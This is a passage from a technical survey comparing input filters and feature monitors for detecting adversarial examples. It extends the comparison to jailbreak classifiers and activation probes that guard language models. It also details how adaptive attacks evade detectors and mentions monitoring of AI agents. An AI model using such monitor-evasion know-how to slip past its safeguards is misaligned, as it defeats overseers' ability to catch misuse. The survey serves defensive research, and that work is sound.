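Li and Li therefore arranged the layers in a cascade. The first stage uses statistics of the first convolutional layer to accept any image that is clearly clean. It passes the rest to the second stage, which adds the statistics of the second layer, and so on. An image is classified as adversarial only if no stage accepts it. The cascade saves computation because most clean images are easy to recognize. On VGG, the first layer alone cleared more than 80% of them.

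The rates multiply along the cascade. If stage $i$ flags a share $f_i$ of the clean images that reach it and a share $t_i$ of the adversarial ones, the whole cascade has

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \prod_i f_i, \qquad \mathrm{TPR} = \prod_i t_i.$$

Adding stages quickly lowers both the false alarm rate and the detection rate. Li and Li set each stage to keep 97% of adversarial images on AlexNet and 98% on VGG-16. Five stages at 97% keep about 86% of them, and nine at 98% keep about 83%.

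The cascade was 83.4% accurate on AlexNet and 90.7% accurate on VGG-16 against the original attack of Szegedy and colleagues. It also scored 97.3% on images produced by an evolutionary algorithm, without training on any of them. Those images look like abstract patterns rather than photographs, so this result is weak evidence of how well the cascade would recognise subtle changes from a new attack.

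Carlini and Wagner tested the method on examples from their own attack, and the first stage caught 56% of them on CIFAR-10 at a false-positive rate of 40%. They also report a false-positive rate of 98% for the full cascade, but they describe a cascade that rejects an image if any stage flags it. Li and Li's cascade rejects an image only if every stage flags it, so only the first-stage figure is a fair test of their design.

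### Density and distance scores

All the methods so far need adversarial examples for training. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, see this as a major drawback of Metzen's branch, because nobody knows how much of the range of possible attacks the training examples cover. The alternative is to model the clean images and flag inputs that lie far from them.

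Their score measures how crowded the neighbourhood of an image is. If $\phi(x)$ stands for the features in the last hidden layer, and $X_t$ for the training images of the class $t$ that the classifier predicted, the score is

$$K(x, X_t) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

A low density score means that few training images of the predicted class have features similar to the input's. In a small MNIST experiment, Feinman and colleagues tracked the score during an iterative attack. The density for the correct class fell as the density for the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed around when the predicted label changed.

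The density score fails when an adversarial image lands very close to the training images of the wrong class. For these cases, Feinman and colleagues added a measure of uncertainty. They ran the classifier 50 times with random units switched off and measured how much its answers varied. Together, the two measures gave an AUROC between 85% and 93% on several standard tasks. Their benign set sensibly included images with random noise, because otherwise a detector that reacts to any disturbance would look better than it is. But on CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found that the density score was higher for the adversarial image than for the original 80% of the time.

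Ma and colleagues proposed another score in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018). It estimates how many dimensions the data seem to have around an image, using the distances from the image to its nearest neighbours in each layer. Lu, Chen and Yu found in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* (2018) that the score was ineffective on examples transferred from another network.

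The best known of these scores uses the Mahalanobis distance, which is a distance that takes into account how much each direction normally varies. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean $\mu_c$ of the features for each class and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes. The score at layer $\ell$ is

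$$M_\ell(x) = \max_c\, -\left(f_\ell(x)-\mu_{\ell,c}\right)^\top \Sigma_\ell^{-1} \left(f_\ell(x)-\mu_{\ell,c}\right),$$

so an image gets a high score if it lies close to the centre of some class. The inverse covariance does the same job as the whitening in Hendrycks and Gimpel's filter, but on hidden features instead of pixels.

Lee and colleagues found that early layers often detected DeepFool examples better than the final features did. They combine the layers' scores in a weighted sum, $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell(x)$, and choose the weights by logistic regression on a validation set. Fitting the weights requires adversarial examples, though weights fitted to the one-step attack also worked for more complex attacks. At a 5% false-positive rate on a CIFAR-10 residual network, the method detected 95.8% of examples from Carlini and Wagner's attack, compared with 82.9% for local intrinsic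 dimensionality.

That test was static, meaning the attack did not target the detector. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked a simplified Mahalanobis detector directly on CIFAR-10, and it missed every adversarial image. A logistic regression on hidden activations missed 98% of adversarial images.

### Moving a monitor to a new classifier

Every monitor depends on the classifier it reads. If the operator replaces the classifier, the new one computes different features, often with a different number of filters per layer, so the old monitor can't use them. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) try to keep part of the old monitor.

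Their detector reads four stages of the classifier, from shallow to deep. It averages each feature map over all positions and uses a small trained layer, the projection, to convert the result into a list of 128 numbers. The four lists $v_1, \dots, v_4$ become the nodes of a graph. The weight between two nodes is

$$A_{ij} \propto \max\left(0, \cos(v_i, v_j)\right) + \mathbb{1}[i=j],$$

scaled so that each row adds up to 1, which means that stages with similar features have a strong connection. In two rounds, each node mixes its own numbers with those of its neighbours. A small network then makes the decision from a summary of the nodes, the connection weights themselves, and a measure of how much connected nodes disagree.

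To move the detector, Vashagh and Razavi-Far freeze the graph part and the decision network. They train new projections for the new classifier, along with a small correction network $R_i$ for each stage. The old classifier keeps running beside the new one, and its node $v_i^s$ serves as a reference for correcting the new node $v_i^t$:

$$\tilde v_i^t = v_i^t + 0.1 \tanh\left(R_i(v_i^t, v_i^s)\right).$$

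The correction can shift each number by at most 0.1, so most of the information still comes from the new classifier.

They tested three classifier replacements on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, a set of object photographs with fewer labelled images. Two were between residual networks of 18 and 34 layers, and the third was from the 18-layer network to MobileNetV2, a compact network of a different type. All four attacks had a budget of 8/255 and targeted the classifier and the detector together. The table gives the average AUROC for different shares of the training data, alongside that of a detector of the same design trained from scratch on the new classifier.

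| Share of data used | From scratch | GraphRectify |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.9% | 76.4% |
| 5% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
| 10% | 85.6% | 90.3% |
| 25% | 85.4% | 91.8% |
| 100% | 85.0% | 91.8% |

Without adaptation, the old detector had an AUROC of only 29.9%. The mismatch between features is one cause, but the attack also pushes adversarial scores below clean ones, so the low AUROC makes the mismatch look worse than it is. GraphRectify's advantage was largest for the move to MobileNetV2, at 85.0% against 78.1%. At 1% of the data, where reusing an old detector would be most useful, training from scratch worked better on average.

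The gain seems to come more from the old classifier than from the reused graph. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far replaced the reference nodes with zeros, the overall average fell from 87.7% to 81.9%, below the 84.0% for training from scratch. The operator therefore has to keep running both classifiers on every image. The comparison with training from scratch slightly favours GraphRectify, because its graph had already trained on the old classifier, while the detector built from scratch had only five short passes over the data on two of the three datasets.

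The attacks may also have been weaker than they could have been. More steps should help an attacker evade the detector, but the one-step attack was the hardest to detect, with an AUROC of 83.6%, compared with 91.2% for the 100-step attack. The longer attacks probably optimized mostly against the classifier, because they always gave equal weight to fooling it and evading the detector. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also cut the gradient at the reference nodes. If the attack used the same cut, its gradient would omit how its changes affected the old classifier's part of the detector, and the AUROC would be too high.

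### A graph of the whole forward pass

GraphRectify compresses the classifier into four nodes, while *NeuroTrace* (2026), by Ben Hmida, Khan and two colleagues at the University of Michigan-Dearborn, keeps nearly all of the computation. It records a graph for each image, with one node for each filter in a convolutional layer and one for each unit in a fully connected layer. Each node stores the mean and size of its activations and the fraction that are zero. The method drops nodes whose activation is below a threshold. The edges follow the flow of the computation and carry the classifier's weights. For a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, a typical graph has about 2,330 nodes and 109,000 edges.

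The detector is a three-layer graph neural network. Each node repeatedly averages information from its neighbours, and the network then averages over all nodes to reach a decision. Ben Hmida and Khan expect an attack to disturb the flow of information between the classifier's layers, and a detector that checks each layer separately could miss this disturbance.

Training used 800 clean and 800 adversarial graphs per attack, and testing used 200 of each. When a detector was trained and tested on the same attack, its accuracy ranged from 96.75% to 99% across six attacks. It caught between 89% and 99% of adversarial images at a false-positive rate of 1%, or two of the 200 clean test images. A single detector trained on all six attacks was at least 99.75% accurate.

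In the more interesting test, the monitor is trained on attacks that use the classifier's gradients and tested on attacks that don't, or the reverse. Accuracy was between 96.67% and 100%, but every value is a whole number of sixtieths, which suggests that the test used only 30 clean and 30 adversarial images per attack. At that size, one more error would lower the accuracy by almost two points.

Ben Hmida and Khan also used unusually strong attacks. To test the method under heavy manipulation, they allowed changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly ten times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. A person would notice changes of that size, and even a simple filter might catch them. The results therefore don't show whether the graph helps detect the small changes that Metzen and colleagues studied. None of the tests included an attacker who tried to evade the detector.

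Time and storage are further obstacles. Ben Hmida and Khan first estimated that extracting a CIFAR-10 graph would take 15 to 25 milliseconds, but they measured 16 to 21 seconds, about a thousand times longer. Each graph also takes up 5.3 megabytes, compared with an estimate of 0.5 to 2. They recommend the method mainly for audits and investigations after an incident, where a delay matters less and a stored record of the computation could be useful.

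## Choosing between a filter and a monitor

The classifier computes its hidden features from the image alone, so a monitor that reads them gets no information about the image that isn't already in the pixels a filter reads. The reasons to choose a monitor are that it needs less computation and is easier to train.

### What hidden features can add

Let $F(x)$ be the features that the classifier computes from an image $x$, and let $g$ be the monitor that reads them. The monitor's output is $g(F(x))$, which depends only on $x$. A filter that computed $F$ and then $g$ would give the same answer on every image, so for any monitor there is an equally good filter. The reverse is false, because $F$ can give two different images the same features. Information theory calls this the data-processing inequality:

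$$I(A; F(x)) \le I(A; x).$$

Here $A$ records whether someone altered the image, and $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

In practice, a filter as good as the monitor would have to repeat the classifier's computation up to the monitored layer, or learn something as useful from scratch. A monitor avoids this work because it uses features the classifier has already learned from its training images. Metzen's branch only had to learn how attacks disturb those existing features, while Gong's filter had to start from raw pixels.

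Carlini and Wagner's static tests on CIFAR-10 come closest to a direct comparison of a filter and a monitor. Metzen's monitor caught more adversarial images than Gong's filter and raised fewer false alarms, though neither performed well enough to use.

Relying on the classifier's features is also a monitor's main weakness. If an attacker alters a picture of a truck until its features at the monitored layer match those of a real photograph of an airplane, every later layer computes the same numbers for both pictures, and the classifier labels the truck an airplane. A monitor that reads only this layer can't flag the truck without also flagging the real airplane. A filter reads the pixels, which still differ, so it may be able to tell the pictures apart.

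An adversarial image can evade a monitor without exactly matching a clean image's hidden features. Feinman's density score failed on CIFAR-10 because most adversarial images had more typical features than the originals. Matching is harder when the monitor reads earlier layers, which have discarded less of the image, but the features in those layers are also less abstract.

A filter is usually a neural network, so gradient attacks work on it too. Its advantage is that an input that fools the classifier may not fool the filter. This advantage is probably limited, because adversarial examples often transfer between networks trained on similar data.

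### Cost, timing and upkeep

| | Filter | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What it reads | The input | Hidden features from one or more layers |
| Extra computation | Its own pass over every input | Usually a small branch or score |
| Delay | Its full running time, unless it runs in parallel | Usually small |
| Earliest point at which it can stop an input | Before the classifier starts | After the layer it reads |
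| If the operator replaces the classifier | Still runs, but needs new tests | Needs retraining |
| What a white-box attacker needs | The weights of both networks | The classifier's weights and those of the monitor |

The amount of added computation varies widely within each design. A filter as large as the classifier roughly doubles the computation, while one built on a few simple statistics can add much less. Most monitors add little, but NeuroTrace is far too slow for live use.

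The delay a detector adds is easier to avoid than the extra computation. An operator can run a filter and a classifier side by side and hold back the label until the filter has finished. The classifier then processes adversarial inputs too, but this rarely matters for images, because a label has no effect until another part of the system acts on it. The operator also has to hold back the label when using a monitor, since a monitor can't start until the classifier has reached the monitored layer.

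Timing matters more when a model's output takes effect while the model is still running, such as when a language model sends text to a user or operates software. *Undercurrent* (2026), a system for running monitors on live language models, distinguishes inline monitors, which can abort a response during generation, from asynchronous ones. Asynchronous monitoring doesn't delay the response, but it may raise the alarm too late to stop it.

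A filter can still run after the operator replaces the classifier, because its input hasn't changed. But its training examples came from attacks on the old classifier, so it needs testing against attacks on the new one. A monitor must be retrained to use the new network's features. GraphRectify reduces this retraining, but only by keeping the old classifier running.

Smaller changes to the system seem harmless. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) describes tests of 768 monitors on language models run with different batch sizes and numerical precision. For a fixed input, a monitor trained under one setting still worked under another.

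The two designs also differ in how much an operator can keep secret. Many systems use a public pretrained network, and anyone who has its weights can compute the features that a monitor reads. The attacker then needs only the monitor's weights, or a good imitation of them. Computing the monitor's gradient also takes little extra work, because an attack on the classifier already computes gradients through the layers they share. A filter is a whole second network that the attacker has to obtain or imitate. This is more work, though the transfer of adversarial examples between networks makes it easier.

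### Text classifiers for language models

Companies that run large language models face the same choice. A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and writes its answer one token at a time. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but some prompts, called jailbreaks, get the model to answer anyway. To catch them, a company can use a separate classifier that reads the text, which serves as the filter, or a probe, which serves as the monitor. A probe is a small model that reads the language model's hidden features, which language model researchers call activations.

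*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first published text-reading safeguard. Sharma and colleagues start with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In chemistry, for example, it permits explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbids helping someone acquire restricted ones. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers of both kinds, and other programs translate, paraphrase and disguise them to add variety. Sharma and colleagues then fine-tune two smaller language models, meaning that they continue the models' training on this data for a new task.

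One of these classifiers reads the prompt, and the other reads the answer and estimates at every token whether the complete text will be harmful, so the system can cut the answer off partway. Reading the answer gives the safeguard a second chance to catch an attack, which an image filter doesn't have.

An early prototype was unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. For the next version, Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and used smaller classifiers. This version, which covered chemical weapons, blocked 95% of a set of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the language model alone. It required 23.7% more computation and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which is only about 19 additional refusals in the 5,000 conversations tested.

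### Probes that reuse the model's computation

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared probes directly with separate classifiers. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Both kinds of detector were trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful, and had access to the same text at test time. The performance of the better probes fell between that of two dedicated classifiers, which cost about 2% and 9% as much to run as the main model. One of these probes cost about 0.1% as much. Anthropic gives these costs as illustrations because the real ones are confidential.

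Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also tried retraining only the last layer of the main model as a detector. This took about 4% of the main model's compute and did roughly as well as a dedicated classifier that took 25%. On prompts like those in training, the retrained layer had a higher loss than dedicated classifiers with similar test results. They think that features from the larger model helped it recognise unfamiliar attacks, which is the benefit a monitor should get from using what the main model has learned.

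A later Anthropic paper, by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describes how to train a probe that scores text as the model produces it. If $\psi_t$ contains the activations from all layers at token $t$, the probe computes a logit

$$z_t = w^\top \psi_t + b.$$

The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but two exchanges may open with the same harmless words before only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of one half throughout the shared opening. To prevent this, the training method averages the logits over 16 tokens to get $\bar z_t$, then weights each position's loss in proportion to $\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)$, where $\tau$ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. This gives very little weight to positions that look harmless and a lot of weight to confident false alarms in harmless exchanges.

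Such a probe needs very little computation. For a 27-billion-parameter model, it takes an estimated 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people tried to break earlier safeguards, the probe almost matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller language models. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

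In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and cover only the user's input. Training on prompts of up to a million tokens cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so they looked for a design that could be trained on short prompts and still work on long ones.

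A linear probe that averages over the whole prompt missed 99.1% of attacks in long prompts, because thousands of harmless tokens outweigh a short harmful request. Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. This probe missed only 3.0%. The table compares it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to judge the same inputs.

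| Test | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks reworded by a language model missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Weighted error over all tests | 2.64% | 2.04% |

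The weighted error penalises false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The paper calls its probes better than language models in one place and comparable in another. The table supports "comparable", and the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. A false-alarm rate of 0.7% would still mean wrongly stopping about one ordinary short prompt in 140.

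The newest comparison is more favourable to probes, though less clearly than its headline figures suggest. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe with about 350,000 parameters on Beam, a language model from their company, Reflection AI. The probe keeps a running summary of the conversation and learned from about a million passages that another language model had labelled harmful or harmless. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a large language model that judged the text of each passage, caught 72.7%.

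At these settings, the probe also flagged 10.8% of harmless passages, compared with 7.2% for Kimi K3. The different false-alarm rates don't explain the whole gap, because the probe led on a measure covering all false-alarm rates up to 10%. But the two were nearly equal at recognising whole sessions that contained harm, with 94.1% for the probe and 92.6% for Kimi K3. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe raised a false alarm in 0.56% and Kimi K3 in 0.03%. The probe was trained specifically to detect cyber misuse, while Kimi K3 followed a general prompt, which probably explains some of the probe's lead.

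Alfano and colleagues also measured how much the probe slowed a live system with 64 simultaneous users. When the probe shared a graphics processor with the language model, output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor reduced the loss of output to 0.6%, but required five processors instead of four. Reading the activations takes almost no time. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports that copying one layer's activations added no measurable delay for a single request and 0.067% for a batch of eight. Most of the delay in a live system therefore seems to come from scheduling the probe and waiting for its score before releasing text.

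### Using both in stages

A probe is cheap enough to check everything, while a text classifier can take a closer look at suspicious cases. If the first stage costs $C_1$ per input, the second costs $C_2$, and the first passes on a share $f$ of the traffic, the average cost is

$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2.$$

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used this arrangement to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe reads every exchange and passes on about 5.5% of the traffic. A classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 then reads the text, and the system combines the two logits:

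$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

The whole system uses about a fortieth of the compute needed to run a single text classifier on every exchange. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra compute at about 1%, down from 23.7% for the 2025 system.

Most of the compute saving comes from using a probe as the first stage. An earlier two-stage version used a small language model there, which accounted for 77% of the compute and passed about 10% of the traffic to the second stage. Replacing it with a probe that uses almost no compute leaves the other 23%, and passing on 5.5% of the traffic instead of 10% nearly halves that. The result is about an eighth of the earlier compute, which matches the reported reduction.

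The effect on refusals is less impressive. During a month of testing on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries, including any correct flags. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues contrast this with the 0.38% from 2025, but their comparison table lists a refusal rate of only 0.073% for the previous generation of classifiers. The single text classifier refused 0.038% and the earlier two-stage version refused 0.036%, both less than the system with the probe.

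Staging can also improve detection, because the two kinds of detector make different mistakes. On recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, even though the probe had been trained on labels from a text classifier. A weighted average of the probe's logits and the Haiku classifier's logits stopped more attacks than either detector did alone. The weights were chosen on the test data, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights worked almost as well.

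Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. Their system accepts prompts that score below both, rejects prompts that score above both, and sends the rest to Gemini. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using the probe or Gemini alone, although the uncertainty ranges are wide. Their work contributed to the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

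OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer sequence for monitoring the company's internal AI agents. It starts with activation probes, followed by a language model that reviews the activity, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally human responders.

Staging has the same weakness as Li and Li's cascade, since the second stage never receives an attack that the first one clears. The first threshold therefore has to be low, which is acceptable for a probe because its false alarms only add some computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that a small loss of quality in the first stage could help an attacker a great deal if that stage is easier to fool.

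### From altered pixels to harmful prompts

Much of the comparison between filters and monitors carries over from images to language models. Like Metzen's branch, probes take little extra compute because they reuse the model's features, and the operator has to retrain them for each new model. Sharing features may again be a weakness. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues expect that probes could do worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because probes sit inside the targeted model.

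The distinction between static and adaptive attacks also applies here. Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks that had succeeded against Beam, and their probe reduced the share of attempts that succeeded unnoticed from 8.27% to 0.56%. This was a static test of the probe, because the program that produced the attacks had received no feedback from it.

The perturbation budget does not apply to language model prompts, because a harmful prompt need not be a modified version of a benign one, and an attacker can rewrite every word. The safeguard should also flag dangerous requests made openly, which contain no manipulation to detect. The attacker must still preserve enough of the request's meaning for the language model to understand it and give a useful answer.

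Monitoring hidden features may be easier for language models than for image classifiers. An attack on an image classifier pushes the hidden features towards the wrong class, so the monitor has to work with misleading features. A language model that gives useful help with a disguised request has probably represented the real request somewhere in its activations, where a probe could detect it.

However, labels for harmful prompts are less certain than labels for adversarial images, because researchers know which images they altered, while whether a prompt is harmful depends on a policy and on someone's judgement. In harmful sessions, Alfano and colleagues inspected passages that were labelled harmless but that their probe had flagged. Many appeared to contain harmful content, so some of the probe's measured false alarms may be labelling errors.

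Without a budget, an attack algorithm also has no defined set of changes to search, so robust accuracy with detection has no direct equivalent. Developers instead pay people to try to break the system, and these testers have found ways past such safeguards. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report about 1,700 hours of this work and 198,000 attempts against their final system. The result depends on the testers' skill and how long they keep trying.

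## How an attacker who knows about the detector gets past it

An attacker who knows about the detector treats it and the classifier as one larger model. The attacker then uses a gradient search to look for an image, within the perturbation budget, that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts.

### One objective for both networks

Metzen and colleagues write this attack as a single quantity for the attacker to maximise:

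$$(1-\sigma)\,J_{cls}(x, y) + \sigma\,J_{det}(x, 1).$$

Here $J_{cls}$ is the classifier's loss on the correct label $y$, and $J_{det}(x,1) = -\log p_{adv}(x)$ is the detector's loss when the right answer is "adversarial". Raising $J_{cls}$ pushes the classifier away from the correct label, and raising $J_{det}$ lowers $p_{adv}(x)$, the detector's estimated probability that the image is adversarial.

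The weight $\sigma$ ranges from 0, where the attack is static, to 1, where it ignores the classifier. At 1, the attacker can usually get past the detector by leaving the image unchanged, because the detector accepts most clean images. Metzen and colleagues therefore counted only images that fooled the classifier when they measured the detector's performance.

Their attack takes small steps in the manner of PGD, using the sign of each gradient:

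$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}\left(x^t + \alpha\left[(1-\sigma)\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J_{cls}) + \sigma\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J_{det})\right]\right).$$

When the two signs agree, the same change helps against both networks, and the colour value moves by the full step $\alpha$. When they conflict and $\sigma$ is below one half, the value still moves in the direction that harms the classifier, but only by $(1-2\sigma)\alpha$, which is $0.4\alpha$ when $\sigma$ is 0.3.

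Metzen and colleagues tried eleven values of $\sigma$ against their CIFAR-10 monitor, with a perturbation budget of one level out of 255. At $\sigma$ values of 0.3 and 0.4, the monitor did little better than guessing and the classifier's accuracy fell below 30%. Testing only one value could have missed this. The same objective is still in use. For GraphRectify, Vashagh and Razavi-Far gave both losses a weight of 1, which has the same effect as setting $\sigma$ to 0.5. Their attacks cut the classifier's accuracy to 9.0%, and the detector classified 70.8% of images correctly at a fixed threshold.

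The attack applies to filters and monitors alike because it needs only the gradient of the detector's loss with respect to the image. A filter takes the image as input, so it yields this gradient directly. For a monitor that reads the features $F(x)$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x J_{det} = \left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}\right)^{\top} \nabla_F J_{det},$$

which combines how the monitor's loss depends on the features with how the features depend on the image. In both cases the attacker ends up with one number per colour value and runs the same search.

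### How much further the attacker has to go

An invented linear example shows what a detector can cost such an attacker. Suppose that the classifier changes its label once the image has moved a distance $m$ along a direction $w$, and that the detector reacts only to movement along a direction $d$. Both are unit vectors, with an angle $\varphi$ between them. Without the detector, the shortest successful change has length $m$. To avoid any reaction from the detector, the attacker has to move at right angles to $d$, and the best such direction is

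$$u = \frac{w - (\cos\varphi)\, d}{\sin\varphi}.$$

Moving one unit along $u$ brings the image only $w \cdot u = \sin\varphi$ closer to the class boundary, so the shortest successful change is now $m/\sin\varphi$. This is 1.15 times the original length $m$ when $\varphi$ is 60 degrees, 2 times at 30 degrees and 5.8 times at 10 degrees.

These factors slightly overstate the extra perturbation the attacker needs, because the detector's score only has to stay below its threshold. Two random directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image are typically about 89 degrees apart, and at that angle the attacker needs almost no extra perturbation to evade the detector. A trained detector should do better than a random one because it learns from attacks that move along $w$. But it can't simply copy $w$, since clean images of different classes also differ along that direction and the detector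 would flag many of them.

Carlini and Wagner got past Hendrycks and Gimpel's principal component filter by letting their attack change only the leading components. The filter measures only the bottom components, so it did not detect the resulting images.

### Tests of ten detectors

For the detectors that are networks themselves, Carlini and Wagner built the larger model explicitly. If the classifier has logits $Z_F(x)_i$ for $N$ classes and the detector has a single logit $Z_D(x)$, which is positive when it flags the image, the combined model $G$ keeps those $N$ logits and adds one more, for an extra class that means "adversarial":

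$$G_{\text{adv}}(x) = \left(1 + Z_D(x)\right)\,\max_{j} Z_F(x)_j.$$

Suppose the classifier's highest logit is 12. If the detector's logit is 0.5, the extra class scores 18 and wins. If it is −0.5, the extra class scores 6 and loses, so the classifier's own answer stands. (The construction needs the highest logit to be positive, which is the normal case.)

Carlini and Wagner then ran their usual attack on $G$ with one of the ordinary classes as the target. An image that $G$ assigns to the target class has fooled both networks. This version has no $\sigma$ to choose, because the loss compares the target only with the highest-scoring other class. When that is the extra class, the gradient changes the image to fool the detector, and otherwise it changes the image to fool the classifier. Attacking Grosse's scheme doesn't require building $G$, since its classifier already has an output for adversarial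 images.

The table gives the average L2 distance between the original and adversarial images, without a detector and with one.

| Detector | Test set | Without detector | With detector | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 1.10 |
| Filter (Gong) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 1.13 |
| Monitor (Metzen) | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 1.34 |
| Density score (Feinman) | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 1.86 |
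| Dropout test (Feinman) | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | 1.80 |

The attack succeeded on every image against both Grosse's and Gong's schemes. The distance between the original and adversarial images rose only slightly on MNIST and by less than 5% on CIFAR-10. Gong's own second-round attack, which followed only the filter's gradient, had failed completely.

Evading Metzen's monitor required a larger relative increase in distortion. In the linear example, a ratio of 1.34 corresponds to an angle of about 48 degrees, though this comparison is loose because real networks are not linear. The distortion is still tiny in absolute terms, since an L2 distance of 0.227, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each colour value by about one level out of 255.

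The density score needed a different attack because it isn't a network with a logit. Carlini and Wagner added a penalty to the attacker's loss,

$$\max\left(-\log K(x') - h,\; 0\right),$$

where $K$ is the density score and $h$ is the median of $-\log K$ over the training images. The penalty vanishes once the adversarial image has a higher density than half of the training images. They first made an ordinary adversarial image, then used it as the starting point for a second search that included the penalty. On MNIST this worked, but the changes were large enough for people to begin to notice them. On CIFAR-10 it was unnecessary, since the density score had already failed the static test.

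Carlini and Wagner conclude that five of the ten schemes gave no extra protection against adaptive attacks, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Results on MNIST were a poor guide to results on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the density score forced attackers to alter images more than any other scheme did, but it was useless on CIFAR-10.

### Detectors that the attacker cannot see

An operator can keep the detector's weights secret, so Carlini and Wagner also attacked detectors without using their weights. For Grosse's scheme, they split the MNIST training images in half and trained a protected classifier on each half. They then made adversarial examples for one classifier and tried them on the other. This succeeded 98% of the time at an average distance of 5.3, compared with 98% at a distance of 5.1 for two unprotected classifiers.

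Secrecy made the attack harder, since these distances are more than twice those with full access. Nearly all of the increase comes from hiding the classifier, and the detector adds only 4%.

The attacker targeting Metzen's monitor knew the classifier and lacked access only to the monitor itself. When the attacker used their own copy of the monitor to make examples that barely crossed into the target class, these fooled the hidden monitor 84% of the time. Making the examples more confident raised this to 98% but increased distortion by 28%. Carlini and Wagner report these figures for MNIST but ran their other tests of this monitor on CIFAR-10, so the CIFAR-10 version might be somewhat harder to fool this way.

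The density score depends directly on the defender's training images, but on MNIST the attacker could build a substitute score with only 5% of the data, none of which the defender had used. The attack succeeded with the same distortion as before.

All these attackers knew which type of detector they faced and had similar data to train on. An attacker who knows less would probably have more trouble. But a detector that depends on secrecy stops working well once an attacker learns its general design, which is much harder to hide than its weights.

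### Dropout and the wrong loss

The defence that held up best was Feinman's uncertainty measure, which relies on dropout, the random switching-off of units. Carlini and Wagner ran the classifier $L = 30$ times on each image and computed

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}\|F_r(x)\|^2 - \left\|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}F_r(x)\right\|^2,$$

where $F_r(x)$ is the list of class probabilities from run $r$. The value is 0 if every run gives the same probabilities. If half the runs are certain of a truck and the other half are certain of an airplane, it is 0.5. The detector flags an image when $U$ exceeds a threshold, which they set at 0.02.

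In the static test, the dropout detector caught 75% of the examples from Carlini and Wagner's attack on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Their first adaptive attack replaced the detector's logit in $G$ with $U$ minus its threshold. The dropout detector still caught 60% of the examples, which would have looked like a partial success if they had stopped there.

The fault lay in the attack's loss. $U$ is made from probabilities instead of logits, so no single value of $c$ suited the whole search, the same problem that Carlini and Wagner had met when they designed their original attack. They replaced the loss with a simpler goal. They fixed several copies of the classifier, $Z_1, \dots, Z_K$, each with a different selection of units switched off, and added up the ordinary attack losses:

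$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \ell_{Z_j}(x').$$

If all the copies give the target label, new random runs will probably give it too, so $U$ stays low even though the attacker never computes it. This attack fooled the detector 98% of the time. It differed from the previous attack only in its loss, since the attacker had the same knowledge in both.

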